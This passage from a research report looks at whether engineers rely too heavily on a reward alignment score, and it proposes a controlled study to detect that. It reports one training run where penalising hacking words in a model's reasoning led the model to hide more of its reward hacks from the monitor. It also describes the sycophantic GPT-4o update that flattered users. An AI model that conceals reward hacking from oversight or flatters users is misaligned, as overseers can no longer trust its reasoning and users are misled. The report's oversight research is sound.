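Luck has a similar effect. Suppose an engineer tries many weight settings, and each would agree with the expert on 80% of all possible pairs, a true TAC of 0.6. If each setting is scored on only 15 pairs, one setting has a 3.5% chance of agreeing on all 15, but 44 independent settings have a 79% chance of producing at least one perfect score. In practice, successive settings resemble each other, which lowers that chance, but the engineer also deliberately moves towards higher scores, which raises it. A perfect score on the first attempt is therefore much better evidence of agreement with the expert than a perfect score on the forty-fourth.

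More pairs reduce the effect of luck. With 148 pairs, the best of the 44 settings would typically score about 0.74 instead of 1.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. It's a good argument, but the Lunar Lander results do not show this happening to engineers. The two participants who tuned longest with the score, for 80 and 89 rounds, wrote functions that succeeded in at least 99% of landings. Perhaps a tuner first removes real mistakes, such as a weight with the wrong sign, and only later exploits gaps in the sample.

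Google has measured such a divergence when a training process, rather than a person, did the optimising. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which is earning reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small, non-production training run in which a penalty for reward hacking mistakenly applied to the written reasoning too. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

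If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly fell from 89 to 80. So the model discussed only about a tenth fewer hacks, although the telltale words fell by more than half. Someone who monitored only those words would have concluded that training was fixing the problem. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

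The run shows that optimising against an indicator can make it unreliable. It does not show overreliance, because no reviewer relied on the missing words to approve anything, and Google found the discrepancy by comparing them with a second measure. A person adjusting eight weights also applies far less optimisation pressure than a training algorithm does, and can read what they are changing.

### Programmers and data scientists with automated aids

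People with technical training can still misread their tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools that show how a model's inputs affect its predictions. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' plots showed. A TAC is easier to read than those plots, so engineers may misread it less often.

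Code review is closer to reward review, because the reviewer reads a short program for faults that don't make it crash. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer started with only the code, and in another third, with a review by GPT-4. The rest started with a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

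| Starting point | Planted faults already listed | Planted faults in the final review | Issues of all kinds in the final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50% (median) | 7.7 (average) |
| GPT-4's review | 42% (average) | 50% (median) | 11.8 (average) |
| Complete list | 100% | Usually 100% | 9.6 (average) |

Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but their reviews contained no more of the planted faults than those of developers who started from scratch. The extra issues in their reviews were mostly minor. If they kept all the planted faults that GPT-4 listed, they found only about one in seven of those it missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). This estimate is rough because it comes from subtracting an average from a median.

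One in seven is well below the 50% that unaided developers found, but the faults GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people, as some of the cancers in the mammography studies were. A fair test would compare both groups on those faults alone. The study is also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted fault is almost exactly zero, but the standard error is compatible with anything from halving the odds to doubling them.

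Developers with an automated review focused on the lines it flagged. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because even those with the complete list took about as long as those with no list, which Tufano and colleagues attribute to the time they spent checking the comments against the code. They rarely looked for problems missing from the list. A reward reviewer with a plot of disagreements could likewise study every disagreement shown without asking which behaviour the sample left out. An alignment score alone doesn't point to particular lines, so it may not narrow attention in this way.

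Developers may still like having the AI's findings first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One presented its review at the start, and the other let developers ask it questions as they went. Developers generally preferred the first, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Like the votes for the TAC, these preferences show what engineers find convenient but don't measure whether they catch more faults.

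*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about AI-written code. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The second figure is hard to interpret because programmers also accept buggy code from colleagues, and the survey gives no comparison. Both figures are self-reported and could be wrong. The most common check, used by 73.3%, was to run the code and look at the output. The equivalent for a reward function is to train an agent, which takes much longer.

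Programmers do not always defer to AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. They then falsely told participants that a person had written one fix and an AI the other. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the label. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones.

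These results count against the idea that engineers accept whatever a machine produces. But engineers who distrust AI-written work may not distrust a reward alignment score, which is a statistic computed from an expert's own preferences. They might well regard it as a measurement rather than advice.

### Good test results and uneasy testers at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

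Before launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

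OpenAI also lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in its user tests. If it used them for this update, the test partly measured what the training had just optimised, though OpenAI says only that the user tests lacked the right signals. An engineer who tunes weights to raise an alignment score and then presents that score as evidence of quality would be making the same mistake.

The decision resembles a commission error, since the people who made it followed favourable numbers despite evidence against them. But that evidence was vague, and it looks stronger in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happened often, giving the numbers more weight may have been a sensible policy that failed once. There is also no record of what the same people would have decided without the numbers, so the case can't establish overreliance.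 It does show that checking is not always enough, since OpenAI's testers looked at the model and noticed something, but the company launched it anyway.

### When a language model is the reviewer

AI agents now do some code review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) predicts that human reviewers will become their supervisors. An agent that reviews reward functions could see the same alignment score as a person and might also rely on it too much.

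Liu and Gao tested language models in a similar position, having them look for security flaws in code with notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines a program without running it. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either assuring the model that a missing safety check was present or warning that an existing one was missing. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and 11 model configurations. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances.

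The difference resembles how the developers handled GPT-4's reviews, checking the problems it raised but seldom finding the ones it missed. A high alignment score is more like an assurance than a warning. The models' behaviour suggests that adding a language model as a second reviewer might not catch the errors that a high score encourages, though it is not evidence about human engineers. Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. When each note was first checked against the code in a separate request, one model regained 12 percentage points of accuracy under false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

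## Designing a study that can detect overreliance

To detect overreliance, a study must compare engineers who see a misleading score with engineers who judge the same reward functions without one. The proposed protocol has three groups of at least 36 engineers each: one without a score, one with the TAC, and one with the TAC and a list of disagreements. Each engineer chooses between two reward functions 30 times. In six of those choices, the worse function has the higher score.

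### The task

An engineer might use an alignment score to choose between reward functions, decide whether to approve one, or tune its weights. Each task can reveal different errors.

| Task | Error it can reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two functions | Commission: picking the worse function because its score is higher | Guessing is right half the time |
| Approving or rejecting one | Omission: passing a function whose defect the score did not reflect | Some people approve more readily than others |
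| Tuning weights | Stopping too early, or raising the score by creating a loophole | Everyone produces different functions and sees different scores |

Tuning is the most realistic task, but it is the hardest for researchers to learn from. Because participants write the reward functions themselves, researchers can't arrange for a score to be misleading or compare how different people respond to the same wrong score.

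The study should first ask engineers to choose the better of two reward functions. Asking them to approve or reject one function at a time would test more directly whether they miss bad ones, but an engineer who approves nearly everything will pass most bad functions with or without a score. Choosing avoids this problem because one of the two functions is always better. Researchers also know roughly how often engineers choose correctly without a score (65% in the grid-world study), which they need to plan the size of the study. A follow-up study could present the same functions one at a time for approval, including good functions with low scores to show whether the score makes people more lenient or more accurate.

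The instructions should ask participants to choose the reward function that will produce the better agent. Researchers should also pay a bonus for each correct choice, so that participants have a reason not to rush. If participants have no competing tasks, the study may still underestimate overreliance among engineers at work.

### Three conditions with the same items

All three groups get the rules of the task, the code of both functions, clips of 12 trajectories, the expert's ranking, and the returns on request. The researcher has to calculate the TAC from only those 12 trajectories. Otherwise the score would give two of the groups extra data about the expert's preferences, as may have happened in the Lunar Lander study.

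All groups also judge the same items, including the misleading ones, because an automated aid often fails on the same cases that people find hardest. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment on steering ships past each other in which the researchers deliberately made the automation err more often on harder problems, because this is plausible in real use.

A group without the aid shows how many errors people would make anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) included such a group in its study of tutoring decisions. On the questions where the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made significantly more errors than those who did not.

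Evidence from other fields conflicts on whether a list of disagreements would help. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience. A computer aid gave them perfect advice on avoiding collisions for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that put one aircraft in conflict with another. Half of the participants had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes, and their performance fell much less at this first failure than that of the other half.

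*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no such benefit from richer displays of an AI's advice. One of the richer displays made participants more likely to follow the advice but no better at telling when it was wrong. They followed correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 68% with a simpler display, and overrode incorrect advice 35% of the time, compared with 44%.

One possible explanation is that the altitude display showed what the controllers needed to spot the mistake. A list of disagreements would likewise help engineers spot a collision ranked too high, but not a loophole missing from the sample. About half of the misleading items should therefore contain a serious disagreement that appears in the list, and the other half should contain a defect that is visible only in the code.

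### How often the score should fail

If 5% of reward pairs were misleading, 12 randomly drawn pairs would contain none 54% of the time (0.95¹²). An engineer would have to judge 120 pairs to see six misleading ones on average. That would take five and a half hours at the pace of the engineers who worked without a score in the grid-world study.

Researchers therefore have to add misleading items, but too many would lead participants to distrust the score. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time can leave people worse off than no aid. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of an aid's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than they caught when working manually. A study in which the score often fails would thus tend to understate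 overreliance on a score that rarely fails.

Psychologists often test for overreliance by letting an aid work perfectly for a while and recording what people do when it first fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) did this with a simulated process-control task. After several trials with a perfect aid, one group received wrong advice and another received none. A control group worked without the aid throughout. While the aid was correct, it made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. When the aid failed, all three got worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice. A study of alignment scores should therefore include wrong scores, because only removing the score would probably underestimate the harm.

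In a similar experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in a space capsule's simulated life-support system. For 42 students, an aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. If the aid had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 2% of the time.

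Each person experiences a first failure only once, so it yields little data. Later failures provide more, but people may behave differently by then. In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues varied whether the critical failure came after five or 20 correct diagnoses, and whether the aid had already failed once at the start. They concluded that a failure affects people more strongly than a run of correct advice does. Researchers should therefore collect data on both first and later failures and analyse them separately, which this sequence allows.

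| Stage | Choices | The score, for those who see it | Feedback on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | Hidden from everyone | No |
| Reliable run | 12 | Right every time | After the first ten |
| First failure | 1 | Misleading | No |
| Mixed block | 17 | Right on 12, misleading on 5 | No |

After the baseline, the score is right on 24 of 30 choices, or 80%. In the mixed block it is right on 71%, which is about as low as it can safely go. The perfect run at the start could also happen in ordinary use. If 5% of pairs there were misleading, 54% of engineers would see correct scores on their first 12 pairs.

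Participants need some feedback to learn that the score is usually right. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants learned the true answer after every trial, so they could judge both the automation and themselves. Giving feedback after every choice in this study would expose each misleading score as soon as participants had responded to it. Instead, feedback shows how agents trained on the two reward functions performed, and it stops two choices before the first misleading score so that the change does not act as a warning. The instructions can state that only ten choices will have feedback. The group without a score needs the same feedback, because the feedback also teaches participants about reward functions.

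The 30 main choices would take about 83 minutes at 165 seconds each, the average time without a score in the grid-world study. Participants can get the instructions and make the six baseline choices in an earlier session. Manzey and colleagues also trained and tested their students before the day of the experiment.

### What to tell participants

What researchers tell engineers about the score can change the result. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) note in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* that people are more likely to accept advice when they judge its source more reliable. Telling engineers that the score is always right would create the overreliance the study is meant to detect, while telling them that it is wrong on six of 30 choices would encourage them to look for exactly six.

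It is better to tell participants, truthfully, that the score is usually right but sometimes wrong, and that they have the material to check it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants used an aid that was right 90% of the time and were told, without a figure, that it was "highly reliable" but "not perfect". Such a warning may not remove the effect. The students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment had been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

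Even with this wording, the researchers would not be telling participants that they chose items on which the score fails unusually often. In their 2004 study, Alberdi and colleagues also did not warn mammography readers that the software would miss more cancers than in the earlier trial. It missed about twice as many, but four of the ten readers who returned the questionnaire thought it had missed the same proportion.

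Because of this deception, an ethics committee has to approve the plan, and the researchers have to debrief participants afterwards. They should begin by asking participants how often they thought the score was wrong and what they thought the study was about, since the answers are useless once participants know about the deception. Then they should explain which items were misleading, why they included so many, and what is known about how often the score fails in ordinary use. Without this explanation, engineers might go back to work trusting the score too much or too little. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data. Since engineers who design reward functions often know each other, the researchers should ask them not to discuss the items until the study is over.

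### Different people in each group

The main comparison should use different people in each group, as the Lunar Lander study did. Someone who has noticed that the score is wrong will stay suspicious of it, and someone who has learned from the score what a bad reward function looks like may do better when they later work without it.

Using separate groups requires more participants, because people differ in skill and comparing each person with themselves removes most of those differences. Suppose each participant judges six misleading items. Comparing two separate groups would take about 64 people under the assumptions explained below. If the same people judged three items with the score and three without, about 26 would be enough, provided that judging items in one condition didn't affect how they judged items in the other.

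Researchers should assign people to groups at random. The baseline choices measure each person's skill before anyone sees a score. Including this measure in the analysis reduces the uncertainty due to differences in skill and lets researchers check whether the score harms strong reviewers more than weak ones.

Many studies instead ask each person for an answer, show the AI's advice, and let the person change the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this kind of procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It shows when people change their minds, but it also makes them do the work they might skip if they saw a score first. An engineer who has already read both reward functions and chosen one can no longer approve the other without reading it. The protocol proposed here therefore shows the score from the start, and includes a group without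 the score to show what engineers would have chosen on their own.

Fatigue and practice can still affect the results within a session. Researchers should randomize the order of the items in the reliable run and mixed block for each participant, and any of the participant's six misleading items should be able to come first among the failures. If researchers need fixed orders, they can prepare several. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) randomly assigned people to one of ten sequences of 30 problems. The better function should also appear on the left in half of the items.

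### How many engineers

Suppose engineers without a score choose correctly on 65% of the misleading items and those with a score on 45%. A study would need about 96 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual two-sided 5% test.

Six judgements by one engineer are not independent, because a careful engineer tends to get more of them right. If any two judgements by the same engineer have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of judgements doubles (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2) to 192 per group, or 32 engineers making six each. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more engineers.

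| Correct on misleading items | Independent judgements per group | People per group, with six items each |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 65% to 35% | 43 | 15 |
| Falls from 65% to 45% | 96 | 32 |
| Falls from 65% to 55% | 376 | 126 |
| Falls from 65% to 60% | 1,471 | 491 |

Skitka's flight simulation gives a rough check on the correlation of 0.2. Students followed 65% of the six wrong directives on average. If every student had a 65% chance of following each one, about 8% would have followed all six, but 23% did. A correlation of about 0.25 would explain the difference and raise the number of engineers needed per group from 32 to 36.

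A drop of 20 points is a reasonable guess, but the true effect could be much larger or smaller. In the life-support experiment, correct responses at the first failure were 36 points lower with the aid. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that players in a question-answering game who first answered correctly switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. The rate rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. These rates appear to be out of all initially correct answers, including those where the AI was also right, so the rate for wrong advice alone could be higher. The players also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made them less likely to switch. A study with 36 people per group could easily miss an effect this small.

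The unaided accuracy of 65% is also uncertain because it comes from a study with few or no misleading pairs, which engineers may find harder. If they are close to guessing on misleading pairs without the score, the new study cannot distinguish overreliance from difficulty. A pilot with unaided engineers would show whether this is a problem.

These calculations also assume that the score does equal harm on every misleading item. Suppose its effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone saw the same six misleading items, the study would need about 137 people per group, because adding people does not make up for having few items. If the researchers prepared 24 misleading items and gave each person six, they would need only about 45 people per group. The extra 18 items would take time to find and check, but the study would need over 270 fewer engineers across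 its three groups.

Each person makes only one judgement on the first failure, so a study with 36 people per group could reliably detect only a fall of about 33 points or more, such as from 65% to 32%. It could detect an effect as large as the one in the life-support experiment, but could not reliably detect the 20-point drop that the main analysis is designed to find.

### Analysing the choices

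In the grid-world study, Muslimani and colleagues compared each participant's share of correct choices across conditions using paired tests. This takes account of differences between people but not between items, so the result could depend on the particular pairs of reward functions. A logistic mixed-effects model handles both. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* used such a model to study when 60 people reported that an aid had silently become less reliable. For the comparison between the score and no score, it has this form:

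$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bS + cM + d(S \times M) + u + v$$

Here p is the probability of a correct choice. S is 1 if the person sees a score and 0 if not, and M is 1 if the item is misleading and 0 if not. The random effects u and v let ability vary between people and difficulty vary between items. The model should also let the effect of the score vary between items and the effect of a misleading item vary between people, or the results will look more certain than they are. Including the third group adds another pair of terms like b and d.

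The effect of the score is b on items where it is right and b + d on misleading items, where d is the interaction. For example, if engineers without a score choose correctly 65% of the time on both kinds of item, and the score changes this to 93% when it is right and 45% when it is misleading, then b is 1.97 and d is −2.79, ignoring the random effects. The effect on misleading items is b + d = −0.82, which corresponds to the fall from 65% to 45%.

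Researchers should test the interaction, but a negative interaction can't establish overreliance alone, because it would also be negative if the score helped when it was right and made no difference when it was wrong. A claim of overreliance also requires b + d, the score's effect when it is wrong, to be below zero. This effect is easiest to interpret as a difference in percentage points with a margin of error.

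*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that one kind of AI help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on items where the AI was right, which was statistically significant, and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but people did no worse than the unaided baseline when the AI was wrong, so these results don't show that the help misled them. The difference is also uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.10 if the two estimates are independent.

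The researchers should publish their main test, planned sample size and rules for excluding data before they begin. They should not drop items afterwards because the group without a score did badly on them. The remaining items would then include some on which that group was lucky, which would make the score look more harmful than it is. Instead, they should use the pilot to identify items that are too hard and remove them before the main study starts.

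### When experts are scarce

Three groups of 36 would require 108 engineers, almost ten times as many as in either existing study. Muslimani and colleagues justify their sample of 11 by the specialised expertise required. That is reasonable for a small first study, but the results are still imprecise. With five people per group and six misleading items each, a study could reliably detect only falls of about 48 points or more.

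Giving each engineer more items only modestly reduces the number of engineers needed. With a correlation of 0.2, doubling the misleading items from six to 12 lowers that number from 32 to 26 per group, and adding more items could not lower it below about 20. Many more misleading items would also make the score look unreliable.

A study without the list of disagreements would need a third fewer participants and could still answer the main question. Several laboratories could also run the same protocol and combine their data, so the results would depend less on one team's habits. If neither is possible, the same engineers could work both with and without the score, half of them starting with it and half without it, and never see the same item twice. The researchers should then also compare the two halves using only the first condition each engineer worked in, because no earlier condition could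 have affected those results.

Novices are much easier to recruit than experts. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and the average study had about 309 participants. But novices may respond differently to wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, online crowd workers were wrong on about 76% of the questions where they saw a wrong AI label, compared with 66% for experienced tutors. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly. A study of crowd workers alone could therefore exaggerate how much experts rely on a score.

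Students who have completed a course in reinforcement learning are better stand-ins, since they can at least read the code. They are suitable for the pilot and for comparing displays. A smaller group of working engineers could then judge the same items to check whether their results are similar to the students', though a claim about engineers would still require a large enough sample of engineers.

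### What the results would mean

With 36 people per group, the margin of error for the effect on misleading items would be about 14 points either way, so finding no difference would not rule out a fairly large loss. Unless otherwise noted, the table compares groups that see a score with the group that does not.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Better when the score is right, worse when it is misleading | The score helps, but engineers rely on it too much. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how often it misleads in ordinary use. |
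| Better when it is right, no clear difference when it is misleading, small margin of error | The score helps, and any overreliance on these kinds of item is slight. |
| Better when it is right, no clear difference when it is misleading, large margin of error | The score helps, but the study was too small to rule out overreliance. |
| Better on both kinds of item | The score may free up time for checking or prompt people to look more closely. |
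| No clear difference when it is right, worse when it is misleading | The score does harm without a visible benefit, perhaps because engineers already get the other items right. |
| No clear difference on either | Engineers ignored the score, the items were too easy or too hard, or the study was too small. |
| Worse at the first failure, but not in the mixed block | Engineers may become more careful after noticing a failure. In ordinary use, where failures are rarer, they might stay careless for longer. |
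| With the list, better than the score alone when it is right and worse when it is misleading | The list makes the score more persuasive without helping engineers recognise its mistakes. |
| With the list, better than the score alone only on misleading items whose mistake appears in the list | The list helps engineers check the sampled behaviour, but not think of behaviour that the sample omits. |

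## Measuring reliance and deciding how much is too much

The main outcome of the proposed study should be how much less accurate engineers are with the score than without it on items where the score is misleading. Researchers can also record when engineers change their minds, what they look at before choosing, and how confident, burdened or satisfied they feel. Some of these measures help explain a loss of accuracy, but none can substitute for measuring the loss itself. Even a clear loss would not show whether the engineers should have checked more, because checking takes time and the score is usually right.

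### Accuracy and changes of mind

Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 measured overreliance by counting how often people follow wrong advice. This overstates the harm, because people would make some of the same mistakes without the advice. Suppose engineers choose correctly on 65% of misleading items without the score and on 45% with it. Engineers who see the score agree with it on 55% of misleading items, and all of that agreement would be counted as overreliance. But engineers without the score pick the same wrong function 35% of the time, so the score accounts for only the other 20 percentage points.

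Another ten of the studies compare each person's first answer with their final one, using two measures that *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also describes. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong. An engineer who starts out right on 65 misleading items and keeps 45 of those answers has a relative self-reliance of 69%.

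These measures can reveal changes that comparing groups would hide. If a misleading score turns ten right answers wrong but also makes engineers look again and correct five wrong ones, the groups differ by only five answers. But both measures require engineers to answer once before they see the score, and the main groups in the proposed study don't. Some people would also change their answer on a second look without any advice, as the mammography readers did. A small extra group could answer twice, as long as the researchers keep its results separate.

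Eight of the 22 studies report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched after seeing its advice. Neither figure accounts for whether the advice was right. An engineer who always switches to the score's choice may decide well on most items and badly on the rest.

### What engineers open and how long they take

For each misleading item, the researcher has already written down where a reviewer could see the defect, so a log of what engineers open can show whether they reached it. Engineers who didn't reach it probably missed the evidence. Those who did and still followed the score either didn't understand the evidence or gave the score more weight. Logs are also more reliable than asking engineers afterwards what they checked, since the pilots in Mosier's experiments remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

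If the code is always on the screen, a log can't show whether anyone read it. The researcher could hide the code behind a button, but this makes checking slightly more work, so every group needs the same button. Screen recordings are another option, but they are laborious to analyse. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled 143 hours of them by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds, for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

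Time is more useful for comparing items within the group that sees the score. Suppose these engineers spend an average of 84 seconds per choice when the score is right. If they also spend 84 seconds when it is misleading, they probably noticed nothing unusual. If they spend 140 seconds on misleading items, and the unaided group takes equally long on both kinds of item, the conflict between the score and the other evidence probably made them hesitate. Some may still have chosen wrongly, so this comparison only helps explain the accuracy result.

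### Why confidence, workload and preference cannot settle the question

Engineers usually don't find out when a score has misled them, so using a wrong score feels much the same as using a right one. Because their ratings reflect that feeling, a group that the score repeatedly misled could report the same high confidence, low workload and strong preference for the score as a group that used it well.

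People can perform better on tasks that they rate as more work. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, had people keep a cursor on target, search their memory for items they had just learned, or do both at once. People generally rated two easy tasks together as more work than one hard task, although they performed better on the easy pair. This comparison depends on how the researchers converted performance on different tasks to a common scale. They tried three methods, which did not always agree, but most of the comparisons supported the result.

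In the same experiments, a display that predicted the cursor's movement greatly improved tracking, but the workload ratings understated the benefit. Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, attribute such results to differences in what affects each measure. Felt workload rises with the total effort people invest and with the demands on their working memory. Performance also depends on how efficiently they use that effort and on whether their tasks compete for the same mental resources. People who try harder can therefore perform better while feeling more loaded. By this account, a reviewer who keeps a suspicious line of code in mind while watching the clips should report more workload than one who reads only the score, and may well choose better. In the cockpit experiments, people also missed an aid's failures without any drop in workload.

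Preference has similar problems. Andre and Wickens (1995) described cases in which users preferred designs that did not give them the best performance. Bailey (1993) had argued that designers should separate preference from performance, and that only performance tests can ensure acceptable performance.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants looked at pictures of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. For half of the pictures, it listed the ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half it showed four similar meals. The 65 people who saw both versions gave these results:

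| | With a list of ingredients | With similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this version | 63% | 37% |
| Trusted this version more | 65% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People preferred the list of ingredients, although it left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, so researchers who measured only overall accuracy and preference would have recommended the list. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

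The experiment shows that preference is a poor guide to which display helps people catch errors. This is a weaker claim than overreliance, because it does not show that the list made people do worse than they would have alone. A separate group without any AI answered only 46% of all the questions correctly, and the paper does not report how that group did on the questions the AI got wrong, so the 48% could be close to what people would have managed unaided.

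Asking participants to think aloud may distort the results too. When Buçinca and colleagues did this with 11 people, mostly graduate students, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, the reverse of the result in the main experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made people analyse the explanations more carefully. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group was small and had a different background from the main participants, but engineers who have to explain each choice may also check more than usual. Researchers should use a separate group for think-aloud interviews.

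### Developers who felt faster and were slower

People can also misjudge their own performance at work they know well. Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each of the 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

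The slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and was measured with tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that started in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included no change. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. The study therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR thinks AI probably speeds up programmers more now than it did in early 2025, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much.

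The follow-up changes the evidence on how useful AI is, but it does not make self-reports any more reliable. A later METR survey (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. They reported a median speed gain of three times, but median gains in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been better calibrated, but they may also do different work or have overcorrected. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

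The engineers' votes in the grid-world study are good evidence that people would want to use the alignment score. Preference and workload are worth reporting because a tool that nobody wants to use can't help anyone. Confidence is worth recording after each choice, because engineers who are as confident when the score is misleading as when it is right have probably not noticed the difference. None of these ratings can show how many bad reward functions the engineers chose because of the score.

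### Whether checking less is a mistake

If engineers do measurably worse on misleading items, that doesn't prove they were careless. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to research on complacency. People who monitor several things have to look away from each of them some of the time, so even someone with a perfect schedule will miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers should first work out how often an ideal operator would check, and call people complacent only if they check less often than that.

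Suppose a reward alignment score is misleading for 5% of pairs, and a two-minute check exposes a misleading score 80% of the time. An engineer would need 25 checks on average to catch one misleading score, which takes 50 minutes. If a wrong choice wastes a half-hour training run, checking takes more time than it saves. If it wastes a week, the engineer should check every time. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, skipping the check is a mistake only in the second case, even though the engineer accepts the same misleading score in both.

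Some researchers have responded by building tasks with a clear standard for checking. In the simulated life-support system, Manzey's group knew which readings a person needed to verify each of the aid's diagnoses, and could count how many of them participants opened. The group told participants to check every diagnosis, so anyone who opened fewer readings than needed fell short. These counts show that people checked less than they were asked to, but they don't show that full checking was worth the time.

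Skitka's flight simulation provides better evidence on that point. The students without an aid caught nearly all of the events that the aid missed, and they didn't steer significantly worse or report significantly more effort than the students with it. The students with the aid therefore seem to have given up accuracy without gaining anything that Skitka measured. Their schedule was probably not ideal, although nobody calculated what the ideal schedule would be.

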